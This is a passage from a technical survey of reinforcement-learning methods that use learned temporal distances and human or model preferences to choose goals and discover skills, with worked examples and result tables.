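where ρ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later time steps counting for less. If the corridor agent spends half its time in cell 4 and half in cell 7, then W = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Apart from a constant factor, W is the discounted sum of distances that a DDL agent minimises. Unlike a dynamical distance, though, these distances do not leave out failures.

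AIM does not need to estimate d directly. A theorem on Wasserstein distances allows it to learn a function f instead, by making

f(g) − Σ ρ(s) f(s)

as large as possible, on condition that f changes by no more than 1 on a typical step. In the corridor, the best f is minus the number of steps to the goal, from −6 in cell 1 to 0 in cell 7. The example again gives 0 − 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5. This resembles QRL's way of pulling states apart, but it applies to the states the current policy visits, so AIM needs recent experience.

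The method is called "adversarial" because training f widens the gap between the agent's states and the goal, while training the policy narrows it. The agent receives an extra reward of f(s′) − b, where the constant b is the largest value of f. Subtracting b prevents positive rewards, which can backfire when an episode ends at the goal. Durugkar and colleagues suspect that another method failed on their tasks because it rewarded the agent for being near the goal, which gave it a reason to stay there instead of finishing. The agent can also receive f as a potential-based bonus, which would not change the best policy.

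In deterministic environments, the policy that minimises W also reaches the goal fastest. When outcomes are random and two policies have the same average arrival time, minimising W favours the one whose arrival time varies less.

In a small grid world, the agent had to walk around a room to find its door and reach a goal inside. With AIM, it learned the route after 100 updates, while an agent with only the sparse reward had not learned it after 500. Regression on step counts also failed, even with up to five times as much experience. This comparison puts regression at a disadvantage, because DDL would not choose a goal that the agent has never reached.

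On four simulated robot-arm tasks, the agents also used hindsight relabelling. AIM sped up learning on three of them, almost as much as a reward based on the true straight-line distance, which is a good guide to travel time in those tasks. It made little difference on the fourth, where the arm has to hit an object so that it slides to a target. Regression on step counts helped when the arm has to pick up an object, slowed learning when it has to push one, and prevented learning on the sliding task. Durugkar and colleagues suggest that the extra reward conflicted with the task reward.

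### Measuring learned distances

Success rates do not show whether the learned distances are accurate. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of a quasimetric learned from images. They trained it on observed step counts for pairs of states up to eight steps apart and on bootstrapped targets for pairs further apart. They then tested it on 20,000 pairs per task from held-out recordings, with equal numbers at every gap from 1 to 100 steps.

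| Task | Average error, gaps of 1–8 steps | Rank correlation, gaps of 1–100 | Return trip longer | Recorded step reduced the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 1.55 steps | 0.85 | 93% | 81% |
| Moving between two rooms | 1.51 steps | 0.80 | 58% | 66% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 1.62 steps | 0.51 | 50% | 59% |
| Moving a cube | 0.74 steps | 0.22 | 52% | 72% |

The average gap in the first test is 4.5 steps, so an error of about 1.5 steps is a third of the distance. Over longer gaps, the learned distances ranked pairs well on two tasks but poorly on moving a cube. Direction of travel mattered a great deal for the block but hardly at all for the arm, which is plausible because an arm can usually swing back as easily as it swung out.

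These figures compare the distance with the time that passed in a recording. A low correlation can mean either that the distance is wrong or that the recorded agent took detours. The last column shows that, on the arm task, a reward based on the decrease in distance would not have been positive for about two in five recorded steps, although some of those steps may really have led away from the goal.

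Even so, the distances were useful for training. Yuan and colleagues compared plain imitation of the recordings with a version that received the learned representation and gave more weight to actions that made more progress. The second version raised success from 68% to 100% on the arm task and from 91.3% to 97.3% on the cube task, despite the weak correlations there. The goals in these tests were only 25 recorded steps away. On a separate point-maze task, the full method did worse than a simple imitation method, succeeding 11.3% of the time compared with 28.7%.

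## Choosing the goal from a few human preferences

A learned temporal distance measures how far the agent is from any given state, but someone still has to decide which state it should reach. In the semi-supervised form of DDL, a person's only task is to choose this goal, which they do by answering *preference queries*. Each query shows a few states that the agent has recently reached, and the person picks the best one.

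### One round of training

1. The program shows the person the final states of the latest episodes, ten on a real robot and five in simulation. On the robot, it adds the current goal as an eleventh option.
2. The person picks the state closest to what they want by typing its number.
3. This state becomes the new goal.
4. The agent practises until the next query. In each episode, it follows its policy for the first 90% of the time steps and acts at random for the rest.

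On the robot, the person received a query every 10,000 steps, or 50 episodes. Each query showed the final states of ten of those episodes, and the person could keep the current goal if none of them was an improvement.

The agent practises reaching a state it has already reached because it may have got there only once, by luck. After practice it gets there reliably, and its random actions then start from that state instead of from the beginning.

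In a long straight corridor, an agent that moves forward or back at random for a 200-step episode ends up about 11 cells from its starting point on average. If it has instead learned to walk to a goal 50 cells away, it can wait there and act at random for only the last 20 steps. Of ten such episodes, the one that gets farthest ends about 7 cells beyond the goal on average. If the person picks that episode's final state as the next goal each time, and the agent masters each goal before the next query, ten queries move the goal forward by about 70 cells. Without the person's choices, the goal would drift in no consistent direction, because random steps lead back as often as forward.

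### Turning a valve with a robot hand

Hartikainen and colleagues tested this on a robot hand with nine joints that had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. In the harder version of the task, the agent saw only small camera images. It practised for eight hours, and during the first four a person answered ten queries, each time picking one of eleven pictures. These choices provided at most 35 bits of information, and everything else came from the robot's own practice.

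The hand learned the task about as well as it did with a manually written shaped reward, which used the valve's true angle, and with VICE. VICE, introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), learns a reward from examples of the desired outcome, in this case 20 images of the valve in its target position.

Hartikainen and colleagues argue that queries take less work than example images, because someone has to arrange the scene and photograph it. Picking a state takes one button press and can be done remotely. For a valve the difference is small, since anyone can turn it to the target and take 20 pictures in a few minutes, and then nobody has to be on hand for the next four hours. Queries save more effort when the goal is hard to set up by hand. The learned distance also mattered, since a reward of −1 per step had failed with images in the simulated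 version.

### Walking robots and the comparison with learned rewards

The best-known way to train an agent from preferences is to learn the whole reward from them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to assign a reward r to every step so that the sums over the clips explained the answers:

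P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

If the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Agents trained on rewards learned from 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in most of eight simulated robotics tasks.

Hartikainen and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots that had to run forward. DDL learned faster and ended with a higher score in every task except Hopper, a one-legged robot, although the run with the four-legged robot was unfinished when they submitted the paper. In their pole-balancing task, DDL needed only one query because the pole starts in the goal state.

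| | DDL | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each query shows | Five final states | Two short clips |
| Queries in the running tasks | 100 | 750 |
| The answers determine | The current goal | A reward for every state and action |
| Learning algorithm | Soft actor-critic, off-policy | TRPO, on-policy |

The comparison is uneven. Picking the best of five states settles four pairwise comparisons, so 100 queries yield 400 comparisons, and the two methods differ less than twofold in the number they use. TRPO also usually needs far more training steps than soft actor-critic, whatever the reward, so the difference in learning speed may have little to do with preferences. Hartikainen and colleagues partly allowed for this by also plotting the older method's score after 20 million steps.

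In these tasks, too, a program answered the queries instead of a person, according to Hartikainen and colleagues' project page. It always chose the state farthest forward as the goal. Forward distance is close to what the benchmark rewards and is easy to read from a single state. A person judging by eye would make mistakes and might care about more than distance.

Even so, there is a good reason for DDL to need fewer answers. Christiano and colleagues found single-frame comparisons much less useful than clip comparisons and would have needed many more of them to match the results, but their answers had to determine the reward everywhere. In DDL, an answer only has to locate one goal, because the step counts supply the reward for all other states.

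### What one chosen state leaves out

Using preferences only to choose a goal state takes few queries but covers a narrower range of tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do one backflip after another, using 900 queries and less than an hour of human time. No final state could express this task, because a robot that has just landed a backflip looks much like one that has been standing still. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that running does not fit their method directly either. They treat it as reaching the farthest state possible before time runs out, which works because the fastest runner gets farthest. The same approach would not work for a smooth gait or for jogging on the spot.

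A person can also choose only from states the agent has already reached. If the valve had a catch that random finger movements never released, every picture would show the catch closed, and no choice the person made could help. Ten queries were enough for the valve partly because it can turn a little at a time, so there was usually a slightly better state to choose.

A third problem is that one picture has to stand for the whole task. It shows the valve's angle but also where the fingers happened to be, and the learned distance covers both. An agent can match such a picture closely without doing what the person wanted. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) proposes stating which parts of a reference state matter. The agent succeeds when

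(1/n) Σ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where qᵢ is 1 for the parts that matter and 0 for the rest, and n is the number of parts that matter. If the state lists the valve's angle and nine joint angles, marking only the valve accepts any position of the hand. Training combines random choices of q with hindsight relabelling, so that a single policy learns to handle many such requests. This is easiest when the state consists of separate quantities, which is not the case for the pixels of an image.

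### Asking whether the agent has succeeded

A success classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a completed task, avoids tying the task to one picture. The agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability. However, a classifier is reliable only on images like those in its training data. The agent tends to find unfamiliar states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, and then keeps returning to them.

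VICE counters this by retraining the classifier throughout, with the user's examples as successes and the states the agent visits as failures, so a state wrongly scored as a success soon loses its high score. Real successes that the agent reaches are also labeled failures, but their score stays up because they resemble the examples. The original method needed many examples and a lot of on-policy data.

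*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) makes VICE off-policy and adds queries to the user. At regular intervals, the program shows the user the state with the highest estimated chance of success since the last query, and the user says whether it is a success. Singh and colleagues first tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. High-scoring states are worth checking because only they can attract the agent by mistake.

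They started with 80 example images for each of three tasks on a real robot arm. The last four columns of the table show success rates over ten trials, in percent.

| Task | Queries | Practice | VICE with queries | VICE alone | Queries alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
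| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The valve experiment compared DDL with VICE using example images and no queries, which is the weaker version here. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the robot usually put the book in the nearest one because the classifier accepted any of them. An agent rewarded for matching a single goal image would always head for the slot shown in that image.

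A classifier gives less guidance far from the goal, though, because its output tends to jump from "failure" to "success", much like a sparse reward. To smooth the output, which isn't necessary with a temporal distance, Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blended images, such as 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image with a label of 0.7.

### Comparisons that only guide exploration

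In DDL, a mistaken answer becomes the agent's goal until the next query. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, reduce the effect of such mistakes with HuGE, a method that uses people's answers only to decide where to explore. People see two states and say which is closer to the goal. A network learns an estimated distance f from these answers, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. The program then picks a past state to revisit, with probability proportional to exp(−αf). With α = 1 and three candidates at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The agent goes to the chosen state and acts at random from there.

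The policy learns separately, by imitating the agent's own past actions after hindsight relabelling. Wrong answers therefore waste exploration but do not reward wrong behaviour, which makes it practical to ask strangers. In a simulated kitchen, 109 people in 13 countries supplied 2,678 answers at times that suited them, and the agent did better with their answers than with those from a program based on a simple reward.

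Torne and colleagues also tested HuGE on a real robot, starting from five demonstrations per task. Picking and placing an object took about 130 answers over 20 hours, and drawing took 150 over six hours. In a simulated comparison with artificial answers, HuGE needed about half as many labels as an agent that used the chosen states directly as goals, as DDL does. They attribute this to the network's ability to apply old answers to new states, which keeps the frontier advancing between queries. The comparison tests how to choose goals, so it provides little evidence about whether a learned temporal distance makes a good reward.

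Better timing can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. DDL, VICE with queries and HuGE query a person at fixed intervals. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes a method that does so only when the agent's progress stalls or reverses. In a simulated cube-picking task, the agent succeeded almost every time with about half as much feedback as one that received it constantly.

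*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses a temporal distance to choose which clips people compare. If one clip shows a robot reaching for a window handle and another shows it pulling the handle, asking which is better reveals little about how to do either. *STAIR* therefore learns the contrastive distance described by Myers and colleagues and mostly pairs clips that are close together in time. In its experiment, people watching clips of a robot opening a window clearly preferred those from later in the task. This bias is unhelpful for learning a detailed reward, but DDL relies on it, since it asks people to pick the state nearest to completion.

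*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combines preferences with a model of task progress and human corrections of the robot. On five real tasks, training took an average of 63.0 minutes, compared with 80.7 minutes for a leading method based on corrections. Unlike DDL, the method required demonstrations, with 20 per task.

### Letting a vision-language model choose

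A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can replace the person. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) is the closest counterpart to preference-based DDL. It takes images from the agent's latest episode and asks the model whether each is closer than the best image so far to completing a written instruction, such as "open the drawer". Images judged closer join a list of up to ten candidates. The model then compares pairs of candidates, and each candidate gains or loses points as chess players do in the Elo system, so one wrong answer has little effect. Every 5,000 steps, the candidate with the most points becomes the agent's goal.

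On seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time. The best competing method, which learned a reward from the same model's preferences at the same query rate, succeeded about 45% of the time. This supports the idea that choosing a goal takes fewer queries than learning a reward, although the competing method may have needed more queries to do well. GoalLadder still used about 4,500 queries on each robot-arm task, far more than anyone would want to answer by hand. Its reward is the negative of the straight-line distance between compressed versions of the current image and the goal image, rather than a temporal distance, and Zakharov and Whiteson warn that visual similarity may be a poor guide to progress. Like DDL, their method only handles goals that a single image can show.

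Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked whether a model should rank several states at once, and trained a reward on the rankings. They treat a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining state. If three states have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

The first factor alone would describe a DDL query, where a person picks only the best. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, with four groups of images per training round.

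| Feedback | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of four | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of five | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Pairs, one request each | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, two requests each | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Longer rankings did not help consistently, and results varied so much between runs that most of the differences between ranking lengths could be due to chance. The gap to the true reward on the door and button tasks is much larger than these differences.

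Some researchers attribute such shortfalls to the use of single images. *CoRe* (2026) has the model compare videos instead, on the grounds that a preference between single states carries little information. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses three images per clip, because one shows too little of the agent's behaviour and 30 take too long to process. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) has a more reliable judge label some of the comparisons and uses those labels to fine-tune the model that labels the rest.

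The camera view also matters. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several views before they found tasks that the models they tested could judge, and they made the robot transparent so it would not block the view. The models had particular trouble with grasping. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in place of GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent never succeeded, even at a simple reaching task.

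## Discovering skills without a given goal

In the preference-based version of DDL, a person's answers move the goal outwards, each time to a slightly better state. Without these answers, the agent needs another way to decide what to practise. It can use a learned temporal distance, on the assumption that states which take many steps to reach are worth learning to reach. The agent then acquires *skills*, repeatable behaviours learned without a task reward, in the hope that some will be useful later.

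Some methods pick distant states and train the agent to reach them. Others reward the agent for travelling as far as it can in a random direction on a learned map, without choosing a goal state.

### Taking the farthest state as the goal

Unsupervised DDL changes one line of the training loop so that the program, rather than a person, chooses the goal. It picks the recently visited state g with the largest predicted distance d(s₀, g) from the starting state s₀. The agent practises reaching g and explores at random from there.

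Hartikainen and colleagues describe such states as a frontier. The goal changes if practice reveals a shorter route to g, so that g no longer counts as far, or if the random actions lead to states farther out.

The rule favours states that the agent reaches late in an episode, even if they are only a few steps from the start. Suppose the agent once wanders into an alcove beside its starting point after 150 steps. The alcove gets a distance of 150 and becomes the goal. With practice the agent arrives in 2 steps, waits until step 180 and then acts at random. Because DDL also counts the waiting time, the distance to the alcove falls only to 91, the average of the step numbers from 2 to 180. A new state that the agent finds at step 190 gets a distance of 190 and becomes the next goal, even if it is three steps from the start.

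Hartikainen and colleagues compared this method with DIAYN, which rewards an agent for having skills that an observer can tell apart. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, give the policy a randomly drawn skill z for each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the agent's state. The reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With two equally likely skills, the agent receives log 0.9 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.59 when the discriminator is 90% sure of the right answer, and 0.69 when it is certain. This reward led simulated robots to walk and jump, and on several benchmarks one of the skills solved the task. But it does not ask for large differences. In the seven-cell corridor, a skill that stays in cell 1 and another that stays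 in cell 2 already earn the maximum.

On the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, unsupervised DDL learned skills that travelled farther than DIAYN's. The skills still varied, for example in the direction of travel. Distance was measured in a straight line from the starting point, which suits a method that looks for distant states. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that this criticism is reasonable, although they took the measure from the DIAYN experiments. They also say that the skills are not guaranteed to be useful in general.

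The double pendulum, a jointed pole on a moving cart, is a better test because success doesn't depend on distance travelled. The agent learned to balance the pole without seeing the benchmark's reward. The paper's explanation is that the agent can reach distant states only by avoiding failure for as long as possible. In this simulator a fall ends the episode, so an agent that drops the pole at step 30 cannot reach a state more than 30 steps from the start.

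The result therefore depends on a hand-written rule that ends the episode when the pole falls. If the episode instead ran to step 200 with the pole lying still, the fallen pole would appear at every step from 30 to 200, at an average distance of 115. A pole that stayed upright throughout would have an average distance of 100, so the same method would select the fallen pole as its goal.

### Separating discovery from practice

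Even the farthest state an agent remembers is one it has already found. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a separate policy to search for new states. Its agent, LEXA, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and trains two policies on episodes simulated by this model. The *explorer* seeks situations where several copies of a prediction network give different predictions, which suggests that the agent has little experience of those situations. The *achiever* practises reaching states shown in images drawn at random from the agent's memory.

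Only the achiever uses a temporal distance. The program trains a network to take two imagined states k steps apart and predict k/H, where H is the length of an imagined episode. The achiever's reward is the negative of the predicted distance to the goal image. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) gives the same formula in its account of LEXA.

The world model eases DDL's need for recent data because it can imagine new episodes from the current policy without moving the robot. LEXA also labels pairs of images from different episodes with the maximum distance, 1. This label can be wrong, since two episodes may pass through neighbouring states, but learning was slower without it.

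Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on 40 goal images in four simulated environments. They compared the learned distance with cosine similarity, which measures how closely the world model's descriptions of two images match. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Method | Kitchen | Moving blocks | Four-legged poses | Two-legged poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
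| LEXA, cosine similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| DDL | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |

The temporal distance did much better than cosine similarity on tasks where the robot had to move objects. An arm can return to almost any position in a few steps, so its position adds little to the temporal distance, while a misplaced block takes longer to correct. Cosine similarity gives the arm more weight because the arm fills much of the image. On the pose tasks, the robot only had to move itself, and similarity to the goal image was a good indicator of success.

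DDL never solved a kitchen task, which Mendonca and colleagues attribute to poor exploration. Without its explorer, LEXA was also much worse at moving blocks. These results favour temporal distance as a reward for reaching objects but not as a way to find them, since LEXA found its goals through disagreement.

### Far from everything the agent has visited

*TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) also selects distant goals, but it measures distance from all the states the agent has visited instead of from the start.

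TLDR learns a map φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, only four in most tasks. As in quasimetric reinforcement learning, training pushes random pairs of states apart while limiting the average length of a recorded step to 1. TLDR measures ordinary straight-line distances on its map, so it cannot represent different travel times in the two directions. It then gives each state in a random sample the score

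log(1 + average distance to its k nearest neighbours)

and picks the state with the highest score as the goal. The experiments used k = 12, but k = 2 is enough for an example. Suppose the agent started at position 0 in a long passage, and the sample contains positions 0, 1, 98, 99, 100 and −40. Unsupervised DDL would choose 100, the farthest from the start. But its nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 steps away, so its score is log 2.5, or 0.92. Position −40 has neighbours 40 and 41 steps away and a score of 3.73. TLDR therefore sends the agent in the direction it has neglected.

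A goal-conditioned policy takes the agent towards the chosen state, with the decrease in map distance as its reward. A separate exploration policy then takes over and receives a reward for increasing the score. In two mazes with 7 and 21 test goals, a simulated ant trained this way reached goals in many parts of each maze, which neither of the two competing methods did.

Bae and colleagues also tested DDL's average travel time as the reward for the goal-conditioned policy. The ant explored less ground than with TLDR's reward, which is based on the shortest travel time. TLDR's reward also did better in a test on a fixed set of recordings, so its advantage did not come only from better exploration.

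TLDR was less successful with images. In a simulated kitchen, the agent handled all six objects during training but seldom did so when asked. Training was also long, at 31 million steps in the larger maze. The robot hand in the valve experiment took about 25,000 steps an hour, and at that rate 31 million steps would take about 52 days.

### Moving far in a random direction

An agent can also learn to cover ground without a goal state. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, drew a random direction z for each episode and rewarded the agent for moving that way on a learned map. METRA trains the map φ and the policy together to maximise the expected sum over each episode of

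(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of neighbouring states s and s′. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The double bars give the length of the movement on the map.

Take a two-dimensional map and the direction z = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reward for one step depends on both the length and the direction of the movement:

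| Movement on the map | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full step forward, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 + 0.64 | 1 |
| Short step forward, (0.06, 0.08) | 0.036 + 0.064 | 0.1 |
| Full step sideways, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 | 0 |
| Full step back, (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.36 − 0.64 | −1 |

As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate positions cancel when the rewards are added up without discounting. The total for an episode is therefore

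(φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z

An agent that rides in a circle ends where it began and gains nothing, unlike the agent on Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

The limit on step length connects the map to time. If two states are ten steps apart, the map can place them at most ten units apart. Suppose a robot can move its legs from any pose to any other within ten steps. Waving its legs can then earn a reward of at most 10 in an episode, while walking steadily for 200 steps can earn 200. The best two-dimensional map therefore uses both dimensions for the robot's position on the floor and ignores its legs. Park, Rybkin and Levine compare this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, and prove that the two are equivalent in a simplified case.

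The agent can also use the map to reach a requested goal without further training. If it is at (0, 0) on the map and the goal is at (30, 40), it runs the skill for the direction toward the goal, which is (0.6, 0.8).

In 2023, METRA became the first method to learn varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and humanoid from images alone, without an external reward. Across five environments, it covered more ground or completed more kitchen tasks than most of the 11 earlier methods. Methods based only on novelty often produced chaotic movement, because a robot with many joints can always find new poses. METRA also beat LEXA in all five goal-reaching comparisons.

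In the image-based walking tasks, the floor was coloured so that the agent could see where it was. Without some such cue, different places on the floor would look the same, and the map could not separate them. Learning to walk therefore required no reward for walking, but it did require observations that changed as the agent moved across the floor.

METRA's map gives the same distance in both directions, so the distance between two states can't exceed the shorter of the two trips between them. Replacing the straight-line distance with a quasimetric, which can differ by direction, would remove this limit. In TLDR's mazes, METRA's agent also tended to return to the farthest states it knew instead of exploring less familiar ones.

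### A different explanation of METRA's success

In theory, METRA limits the length of every step. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a MISL Fly?* that its program uses a single penalty for all recorded steps, so it limits only their average squared length. When they trained METRA on the ant and measured 10,000 steps, the average squared length was 0.988, very close to the limit, but the individual values varied widely.

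This loosens the connection to time, because the map distance between two states can exceed the number of steps between them. For example, if half the steps have a squared length of 0.2 and the rest 1.8, the average is 1, but 100 of the longer steps can cover about 134 units on the map.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues explain METRA as a form of contrastive learning instead. Its objective aligns each movement on the map with the skill the agent was following. A contrastive objective does this too, but also pushes the movement away from other, randomly drawn skills. They prove that METRA's limit on the average step has approximately the same effect as this push. Replacing METRA's objective with the contrastive one left the ant's coverage unchanged.

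Contrastive successor features (CSF) uses the contrastive objective to learn the map. It predicts the total future movement on the map as a list of numbers, called *successor features*. If the predicted movement is (30, 40) and z is (0.6, 0.8), the predicted return is 30 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.8 = 50. CSF performed about as well as METRA on six tasks, although METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

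METRA's results are therefore weaker evidence for temporal distance than they first seemed. CSF still keeps METRA's reward for moving in a consistent direction from one state to the next. When Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues scored steps against skills in other ways, performance collapsed. Rewarding the policy with the full contrastive objective also failed, apparently because its second part discouraged exploration. Moving in a consistent direction on the map seems to matter more than the strict limit that would make the map's distances temporal.

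### Behaviour that returns to where it started

A reward for going far works poorly for repetitive behaviour. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, wanted to combine METRA with recordings of human motion, but found that METRA's reward falls to zero over a repeated movement. They described the humanoid's body relative to itself, without its position in the room, so a full stride returns the humanoid to the state it started in.

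Suppose the map places four poses of a stride at the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and the humanoid then returns to the first pose. With z = (1, 0), the four rewards are 1, 0, −1 and 0, which sum to zero, as do the rewards for every other direction. Adding the humanoid's position in the room, or a clock, would give each stride a different end point, but Rho and colleagues found that the map then mostly recorded the added information, and the agent concentrated on changing that instead of learning meaningful movements.

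Rho and colleagues also sought guidance for skill discovery because their humanoid had 69 controllable joint movements, far more than the usual test robots. When trained with METRA, it moved its arms, legs and head independently and without recognisable purpose. Earlier researchers had guided skill discovery with language models or videos, but Rho and colleagues considered that guidance too general for such a complex body.

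RGSD starts from 20 recorded motions, such as walking, sidestepping and punching. Contrastive training gives each recording its own direction on a sphere. The agent then receives a DIAYN-style reward for being in states that match the chosen direction. This reward depends on the agent's pose, not on its progress away from an earlier pose, so the agent keeps earning it by repeating a stride. Directions near that of a recorded motion produce variations on the motion. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep along many different curves.

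RGSD scored 9.4 on a measure of how much its movement differed from recorded running, and METRA scored 140.3 (lower is better). The measure favours RGSD, which had seen the recordings, but METRA's movements were also visibly disordered. However, RGSD needs human input to discover skills, because people had to supply examples of movements worth learning.

Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, solved the problem of repetition by changing the shape of the map. For a chosen number L, their method, PSD, arranges states around a circle of diameter L so that states L steps apart lie opposite each other. A full cycle takes 2L steps. Each step should then have length

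L sin(π/2L)

and the reward is exp(−κΔ²), where Δ is the difference between the actual and the desired step length, and κ sets how strictly the reward treats errors. With L = 2, the states form a square inside a circle of diameter 2, and each side has a length of 1.41. An agent that goes round the square receives the full reward of 1 at every step, although it keeps returning to its starting point.

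Changing L changes the length of the movement cycle. With L = 20, the ant repeated its movement about every 40 steps. PSD tests longer and shorter cycles as the agent improves to find which ones the body can perform, so no one has to specify a range in advance. PSD also learned periodic movements from images.

Being able to vary the rhythm helped on tasks such as jumping over irregularly spaced hurdles. HalfCheetah achieved an average return of 3.8 with PSD's skills and 1.9 with METRA's, although results varied a lot between runs. All the methods also received a reward for forward speed in this comparison, because PSD alone does not reward the agent for travelling. Park, Cho and colleagues then added METRA's reward to PSD's, without the speed reward. The combined agent could vary direction and rhythm separately, so the two methods seem complementary.

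### Old episodes and unfamiliar starting points

METRA also uses its past experience inefficiently. It stores the direction z the agent was following in each episode, but the map keeps changing during training. An episode that went east on an earlier map may go north-east on the current one, while its stored label is still east. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls this *semantic drift*.

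GenDa gives the episode a new label based on the direction it travels on the current map. If the episode now runs from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the new direction is (0.6, 0.8). This is hindsight relabelling applied to skills instead of goals. Relabelling alone could let the map place every episode in nearly the same direction, since each would still match its label, so the training objective includes an additional term that spreads the directions out.

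GenDa also changes what the policy observes. METRA's agents always started training from the same place and observed their position, so they learned movements that worked only there. When an agent started somewhere else, the same skill followed a different path. GenDa's policy receives a compressed observation that leaves out, as far as possible, what the map already records. This removes much of the information about location but keeps the state of the body.

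To test whether the skills were reusable, Park, Oh and colleagues trained a second policy to reach goals by choosing among these skills. The table shows this policy's average success rates in percent.

| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35 | 52 | 83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 8 | 4 | 68 |
| Humanoid, difficult maze | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| Four-legged robot, usual start | 50 | 81 | 78 |
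| Four-legged robot, random start | 1 | 4 | 35 |
| Dog, usual start | 1 | 1 | 55 |

METRA's skills worked well enough in familiar states but were nearly useless from a random starting point. Covering a large area during training is therefore poor evidence that skills will be useful elsewhere. The dog has 38 action dimensions, and neither of the older methods learned to control it properly.

GenDa also needed less practice. Its humanoid reached 73% of goals from the usual start after 2 million steps, compared with 83% after 10 million. Longer training still helped in the difficult maze, raising success from 14% to 41%. The image-based version still did worse with new backgrounds, although compressing the observation helped. When the researchers replaced the floor with plain colours, the four-legged robot kept 81% of its coverage with compression and 41% without it. With colour gradients, it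 kept 62% and 23%, respectively.

### When a distant state is worth reaching

The assumption that distant states are useful is true almost by definition in walking tasks, because researchers usually measure success by how much ground the robot covers. It is also reasonable in tasks that involve moving objects. An arm can reach many positions quickly but takes longer to open a cupboard and put something inside, so a large temporal distance can indicate a more interesting change.

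But the number of steps between two states doesn't measure how useful it is to get from one to the other. If a robot has a light switch five steps away on one side and an empty corridor 200 steps long on the other, a method that seeks only distance will learn to reach the end of the corridor before it learns to reach the switch. Precise work has the same problem. A plug just outside a socket may be only a few steps from being fully inserted, so inserting it hardly changes the distance. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that maximising temporal distance encourages large movements and makes fine manipulation harder to learn.

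Seeking distant states can also favour damage, depending on how a method measures distance. Suppose a robot knocks a glass off a table at step 20 of a 200-step episode, and the broken glass stays where it fell. DDL would count the broken glass as 110 steps from the start on average, because it is present in every state from step 20 to step 200. A state the robot passes through once, at step 90, is only 90 steps away. Unsupervised DDL would therefore prefer the broken glass as a goal, and practice would not make it seem much closer, because breaking the glass sooner only leaves it broken for longer.

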